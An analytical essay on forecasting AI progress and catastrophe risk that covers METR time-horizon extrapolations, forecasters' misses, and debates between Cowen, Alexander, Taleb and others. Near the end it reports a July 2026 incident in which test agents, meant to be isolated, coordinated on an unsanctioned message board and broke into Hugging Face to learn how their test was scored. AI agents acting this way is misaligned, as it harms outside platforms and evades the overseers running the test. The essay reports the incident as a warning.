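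Individual forecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk, so a government can't yet use these track records to choose between someone who puts that risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10%.

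More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. In October, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most, AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they were at $100 billion by July. Todd also underestimated progress. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027, and now calls that estimate "woefully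 off". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty had been about 2054.

Todd identifies two mistakes in his forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

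Some forecasts were more accurate. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 points. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

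### Turning a growth rate into a date

Many timeline models start from a measure published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. If the horizon is $H_0$ today, the work in question needs a horizon of $H^*$, and the horizon doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

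$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}.$$

Going from three hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 9.4 doublings, which would take 38 months at four months per doubling, or 52 months at five and a half. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four in early 2026. Partly for that reason, he moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI so good at coding that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

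The date when a given horizon is reached is easier to forecast than the horizon on a given date. After three years, those two doubling times give horizons that differ by a factor of more than five, but the dates differ by only 14 months. With three doublings a year, the wait is about 3.1 years. With one and a half it is 6.3 years, and with four and a half it is 2.1. Slower growth therefore adds about three years to the wait, while an equal change toward faster growth removes only about one, so a forecaster's most likely year tends to come before her median year.

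In *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of this kind, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

The doubling time may be shrinking. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, the 38-month wait falls to 25 months. After 40 months the formula gives an infinite horizon. A few years of noisy data can't settle whether the right figure is 10% or zero, so the forecast depends heavily on which one the modeller assumes. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists this dispute among the "huge weaknesses" of the method. Another is that nobody knows what horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite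 one would be.

Even today's horizon is hard to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. METR's tests contain few tasks that long, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

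A more basic criticism is that the tests are too tidy. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. The figures in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long. For the start of September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of nearly 27 hours, while OpenAI's data imply about 12 minutes. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the date by only five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, and if he is right, the models' growth rate is also wrong. He concedes that Anthropic has published too little for him to include it properly.

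In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own *AI 2027* scenario and found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace in it, which they later revised to 75%. They also admitted that their published graph of time horizons contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but 104% of the pace on a correct one.

In November 2026 METR published an estimate that led forecasters to change their forecasts again. Its staff had spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing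 the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses the redactions.

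Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, they had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. They all now think AI that can replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Naam and METR could both be right, since METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks and Naam's data cover ordinary, messy work. But a research staff also does messy work, so Naam's data are a good reason to doubt the 2027 date.

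### From capability to catastrophe

These misses give the black swan critic some support. Superforecasters gave AI's result at the Mathematical Olympiad a 2.3% chance. If METR's uncertain estimate is about right, Lifland and colleagues also gave under 4% to a speed-up that has now taken place. Both cases suggest that the forecasters were overconfident. But they had put a probability on each outcome, so neither was a black swan for them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had expected something like the speed-up at Anthropic, and was surprised mainly that so many people, including METR's own staff, had not.

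Much of the error looks like a bias that forecasters can correct, as Todd did. But they can't correct it just by predicting faster progress in everything. That would have made the forecasts of climate technology worse, and *AI 2027* already predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred.

Correcting a bias about capability changes only part of an estimate of catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires AI above some level of capability, its probability is

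$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{capable AI}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{capable AI}).$$

Suppose a superforecaster arrived at 1% by giving sufficiently capable AI a 20% chance of arriving before the deadline, and catastrophe a 5% chance if it does. If the past two years persuade her that such AI is certain to arrive in time, her estimate rises fivefold, to 5%. It can go higher only if she also decides that such AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe, and FrontierMath scores provide very little evidence about that.

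AIRO's forecasts also respond only moderately to capability. When the Institute had each AI model assume that the best system would score highly in six months' time, the forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take it from 0.47% to about 0.67%. METR also treated capability and catastrophic risk as separate questions at Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

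Faster progress could still change the second factor. It leaves less time to work out how to control the systems, which is why Lifland and colleagues want developers to pause or slow down. It could also bring smaller failures early enough for people to learn from them. To estimate the second factor, forecasters would need evidence about how often AI systems act against their developers' intentions and how reliably people can stop them. The tournament's resolved questions covered AI benchmarks, weapons and energy technology, and they provide almost no evidence of this kind.

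## Dismissal, precaution or a danger already foreseen

Governments have to decide what to do about AI without good evidence on how reliably people can control it. Some writers conclude from this lack of evidence that development should go ahead, and others that developers should first prove their systems safe. A third group argues that the uncertainty is overstated, because experts have described the danger for years.

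### Going ahead

The economist Tyler Cowen argued for going ahead with AI in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He says that nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring. The press made the scientific revolution possible and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and he thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, by which he means considering every specific scenario, including extinction, pretty unlikely. He also thinks that arguing about the risk distorts people's judgement and makes them more and more pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything ends than how everything goes on working.

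Cowen anticipates being asked whether anyone would board a plane while radically uncertain that it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground. Most living Americans have known only relative safety and slow technological change, and he expects that period to end whatever they decide about AI. If the United States waited, China might build the technology first. He does support alignment work and has funded some of it.

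Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody can predict anything about a situation, it will be fine. His example is an alien starship 100 miles long that astronomers spot on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that wouldn't be a reason to relax. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill everybody, but that wouldn't make the chance of it 1%, because the items aren't equally likely.

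Past frequencies don't establish how high the risk is either. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species replaced its ancestor in the human line, and he says the newcomers wiped out the older species every time, which suggests a risk near 100%.

A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk* pointed out that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic as well as pessimists more optimistic. Cowen expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, but his own argument implies that he can't know this.

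Alexander is right about the fallacy, but he barely addresses Cowen's claim that nobody can choose to stay put. That claim was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. Since September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they want to pace development, so some slowdown is at least possible. It is much less clear whether rival countries would join in.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who think nobody can justify an estimate of the extinction risk, draw a more modest conclusion than Cowen. They want governments to prefer measures that would help even if the risk were negligible. Making software harder to break into would qualify, since criminals already attack it. Their rule doesn't assume that things will be fine, so Alexander's objection doesn't apply to it. But a long pause in development would fail their test because it would be very costly if the risk were negligible, even though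 it might be well worth the cost if the risk were 10%. A government that applied the rule strictly would make its most expensive decisions as if the risk were close to zero, and someone would have to justify that estimate too.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi goes further in a video that *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) quotes at length. She calls it baseless to say that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030. She argues that the prediction depends on machines soon being able to build machines smarter than us, but that nobody can say exactly what operations this would require, because anyone who knew would already have built such a machine. So she sees "no rational basis for concern".

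Olle Häggström, a mathematician who works at the same institute in Stockholm, compares this with a passage from *The Black Swan* about a Stone Age thinker trying to forecast the future. If he fails to predict the wheel, he will miss nearly everything that matters, but if he can predict it, he already knows what a wheel looks like and is on his way to building one. Taleb was pointing out how hard it is to predict technology. Hattiangadi treats that difficulty as a reason to ignore a technology altogether. Häggström objects that nothing in her argument is specific to AI, so it would justify ignoring other technologies too. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Häggström says that by Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford's dismissal was justified and the 1939 letter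 warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons had no rational basis.

Her argument is also weak for a reason specific to AI. The operations that a modern AI system performs come from training rather than from developers writing them out, and the developers often can't explain them afterwards. Nobody could have listed in advance the steps by which AI would reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. The lack of a blueprint is therefore poor evidence that AI won't surpass people by 2030, although none of this shows that it will.

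### Precaution against ruin

Taleb thinks ignorance is a reason to hold back. In conversation with Ferriss (2023), he described an airline that thinks its pilot is good but is uncertain about his skills. No sensible passenger would board, and the more uncertain the airline is, the stronger the reason to take another plane. Taleb reasons the same way about the climate, arguing that people should pollute less if the models are unreliable.

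Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, turned this attitude into a rule. If an action is suspected of risking severe harm to the public, its proponents have to establish with "scientific near-certainty" that it is safe. The rule applies only where the harm could spread through the whole system and be irreversible, as with extinction. They call this ruin, and their main argument is about repetition. If each trial carries a probability $p$ of ruin, independently of the others, the chance of surviving $n$ trials is

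$$(1-p)^n.$$

If each trial carries a 1% risk of ruin, the chance of surviving 100 trials is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. If the risk is one in 10,000, the chance of survival takes 10,000 trials to fall to about 37%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the trials continue. Someone who accepts a small risk once because it is small has the same reason to accept it again. On this argument, people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

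If developers released ten leading models a year, and each carried a 1% risk of ruin, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving the decade. At 0.1% each, the chance would be 90%. But these figures assume that every release brings a new risk of the same size. If the risk started at 1% and halved with each release, the chance of surviving indefinitely many releases would be about 98%. The 1% could also be the chance that all such models are lethal. In that case a hundred releases would be no more dangerous than one, because surviving the first would show that the models are not lethal.

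A good record is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the next system resembles the last. Advocates of AI safety think it will differ in the respect that matters most, because a more capable system can do things that its predecessors couldn't. Years of harmless chatbots would then be about as informative as the turkey's thousand days of feeding. Häggström adds that trial and error has served humanity well because when an inventor died in a plane crash, others could learn from the mistake and improve the design. A misaligned superintelligence might leave nobody to learn. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likens the AI race to Russian roulette, according to *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026). Taleb and colleagues had used the same comparison to argue against growing genetically modified crops to prevent famine.

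Taleb, however, has declined to apply his precautionary principle to AI. On the podcast episode *Nassim Taleb on What Everyone Gets Wrong About Being Antifragile*, in the same week in 2023 as an open letter calling for a halt to AI development, he said that AI wasn't running traffic lights or anything else consequential, and that he saw nothing spreading the way a pandemic does. In September 2024 he told Walker that people can shut down a computer, and that his principle restricts releasing modified organisms into nature but not research on them. Walker asked what he would say if AI could automate AI research and so make itself smarter. "Let's worry about it," Taleb answered. "Then you put constraints."

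That condition is now partly met. In November 2026 METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. But people still direct the research, and Lifland and his co-authors don't expect AI to be able to replace a whole research staff until 2027. It is unclear whether this has changed Taleb's mind. In a February 2026 Bloomberg interview, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*, his warnings about AI concerned overpriced shares and possible bankruptcies among software companies.

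Taleb's answer to Walker is hard to reconcile with the 2014 paper's claim that evidence comes too late to be useful when the danger is ruin. He could reply that the paper's case for precaution also requires a mechanism by which harm spreads, and that he sees none in AI. But people disagree about whether such a mechanism exists even in older technologies. According to the journalist Scott Patterson, who joined the conversation with Ferriss, Taleb's co-author Rupert Read disputes Taleb's view that nuclear power doesn't need this kind of precaution. Parrott Lab, a plant genetics group at the University of Georgia, says that the case against genetically modified crops ignores biological realities.

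Tetlock, Lu and Mellers worry that anyone could veto anything, and this worry applies to the 2014 principle too. Taleb and colleagues had answered an earlier version of it: a pedestrian who dies crossing the road doesn't cause anyone else to die, so the principle doesn't apply to him. That answer covers ordinary risks but not far-fetched stories about the end of the world. For those, they allow that some risks are "practically of probability zero", which amounts to setting a probability threshold without specifying its value.

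Advocates of the precautionary principle can't easily do without probabilities. They treat the harm from ruin as infinite, and infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so by their reasoning a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than a one-in-a-trillion chance. Giving up a technology can also carry a risk of ruin. Cowen expects AI to help against other existential risks. If he is right, building AI and abandoning it both have infinite expected harm, and the principle gives no basis for choosing between them.

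In practice Taleb does compare probabilities. When Ferriss asked whether someone could use the precautionary principle against a new vaccine, Taleb said he'd had to weigh the vaccine against COVID-19, which worried him much more. He decided to take it once about a billion people had been vaccinated. That was sensible, but it meant trusting the vaccine's good record so far.

The forum post *The basic argument for AI safety* argues that if there is even a 1% chance that within a decade people will develop a technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive, the risk deserves urgent research and investment in precautions. The 1% is the chance that such a technology arrives, not the chance of extinction, so someone who agrees with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 could still accept the argument. It supports spending money on safety, but a ban would need a good deal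 more justification.

### The gray rhino

Some people think an AI catastrophe would come as no surprise, and Michele Wucker's term "gray rhino" seems to fit such an event. Jaye (2017), in *Do "Gray Rhinos" Pose a Greater Threat Than Black Swans?*, describes a gray rhino as a "highly likely yet ignored threat". Wucker's list of the five leading gray rhinos in Carnegie Council's *Move Over Black Swan, Here Comes the Gray Rhino* (2016) included climate change and political instability in the United States, but not AI.

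Writers who apply the term to AI don't always have catastrophe in mind. Monahan (2024), in *We asked the world's leading experts and employers*, used it about the future of work. The Chinese vice-premier Ding Xuexiang came closer to catastrophe at Davos in January 2025, where China Daily (2025) reported that he warned of a "grey rhino" if global competition in AI continued without order or regulation. The official account, Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), also ties the phrase to "disorderly competition" between countries. Ding compared AI to a car whose driver can't safely accelerate without knowing that the brakes work, and he wanted the United Nations to take the central role in making rules. He was warning about a race, which could lead to a catastrophe, but he didn't say that a catastrophe was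 probable.

Public warnings show that many people saw the danger coming. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Prominent computer scientists put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war in a one-sentence statement, which the sceptical letter *Existential Risk?* quotes. Even Dario Amodei, who criticised "doomerism" in a January 2026 essay, questioned in the same essay whether humanity was mature enough for the power it was about to gain, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reports.

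An incident in July 2026 resembled the warnings. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated the following month and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

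Researchers had long worried that AI systems would pursue a good score by unauthorised means, so this type of behaviour was familiar. The break-in also counts against Taleb's answer to Walker. The agents did their damage during a test, so restricting only the release of finished systems would not have prevented it. People can shut down a computer, but they first have to notice what it is doing. Still, the break-in was very far from a catastrophe and is weak evidence about how likely one is.

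To count as a gray rhino, a danger must also be neglected. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote that after the early warnings "we moved on" and started using AI to plan children's birthday parties. Six months later Coxon's resignation post put the subject back in the news. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* denies that people neglect the risk. But people can pay attention to a danger without doing much about it. According to Hubinger, Anthropic still has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

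It is harder to show that an AI catastrophe is probable. Most people would not call even Hubinger's figure of more than 10% highly likely, and both the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and the sceptics gave lower ones. Someone as nearly certain of extinction as Yampolskiy can consistently call it a grey rhino. For almost everyone else who has given a number, it is closer to a grey swan, which people can imagine without thinking it likely. The stakes would make even a 10% chance of extinction more than enough reason to act. The rhino label better suits smaller failures, such as another serious break-in by AI agents, which has been both an obvious and a probable danger since July 2026.

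People can also foresee a type of disaster and be wrong about the form it will take. Taleb told Ferriss that he and his colleagues had worried about a great pandemic for years and had thought it would be Ebola. It turned out to be COVID-19. Their foresight was still useful, because some precautions don't depend on which disease arrives. Taleb gave the example of the Ottomans and Austrians, who made travellers wait for days in quarantine stations at the first sign of trouble.

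The break-in at Hugging Face was similar. Someone who had predicted that AI agents would cheat on tests would have been right, but might not have thought to look for a message board shared by a thousand agents that were supposed to be isolated. But OpenAI could have stopped the attack without foreseeing the message board, by keeping the agents from reaching any outside system.
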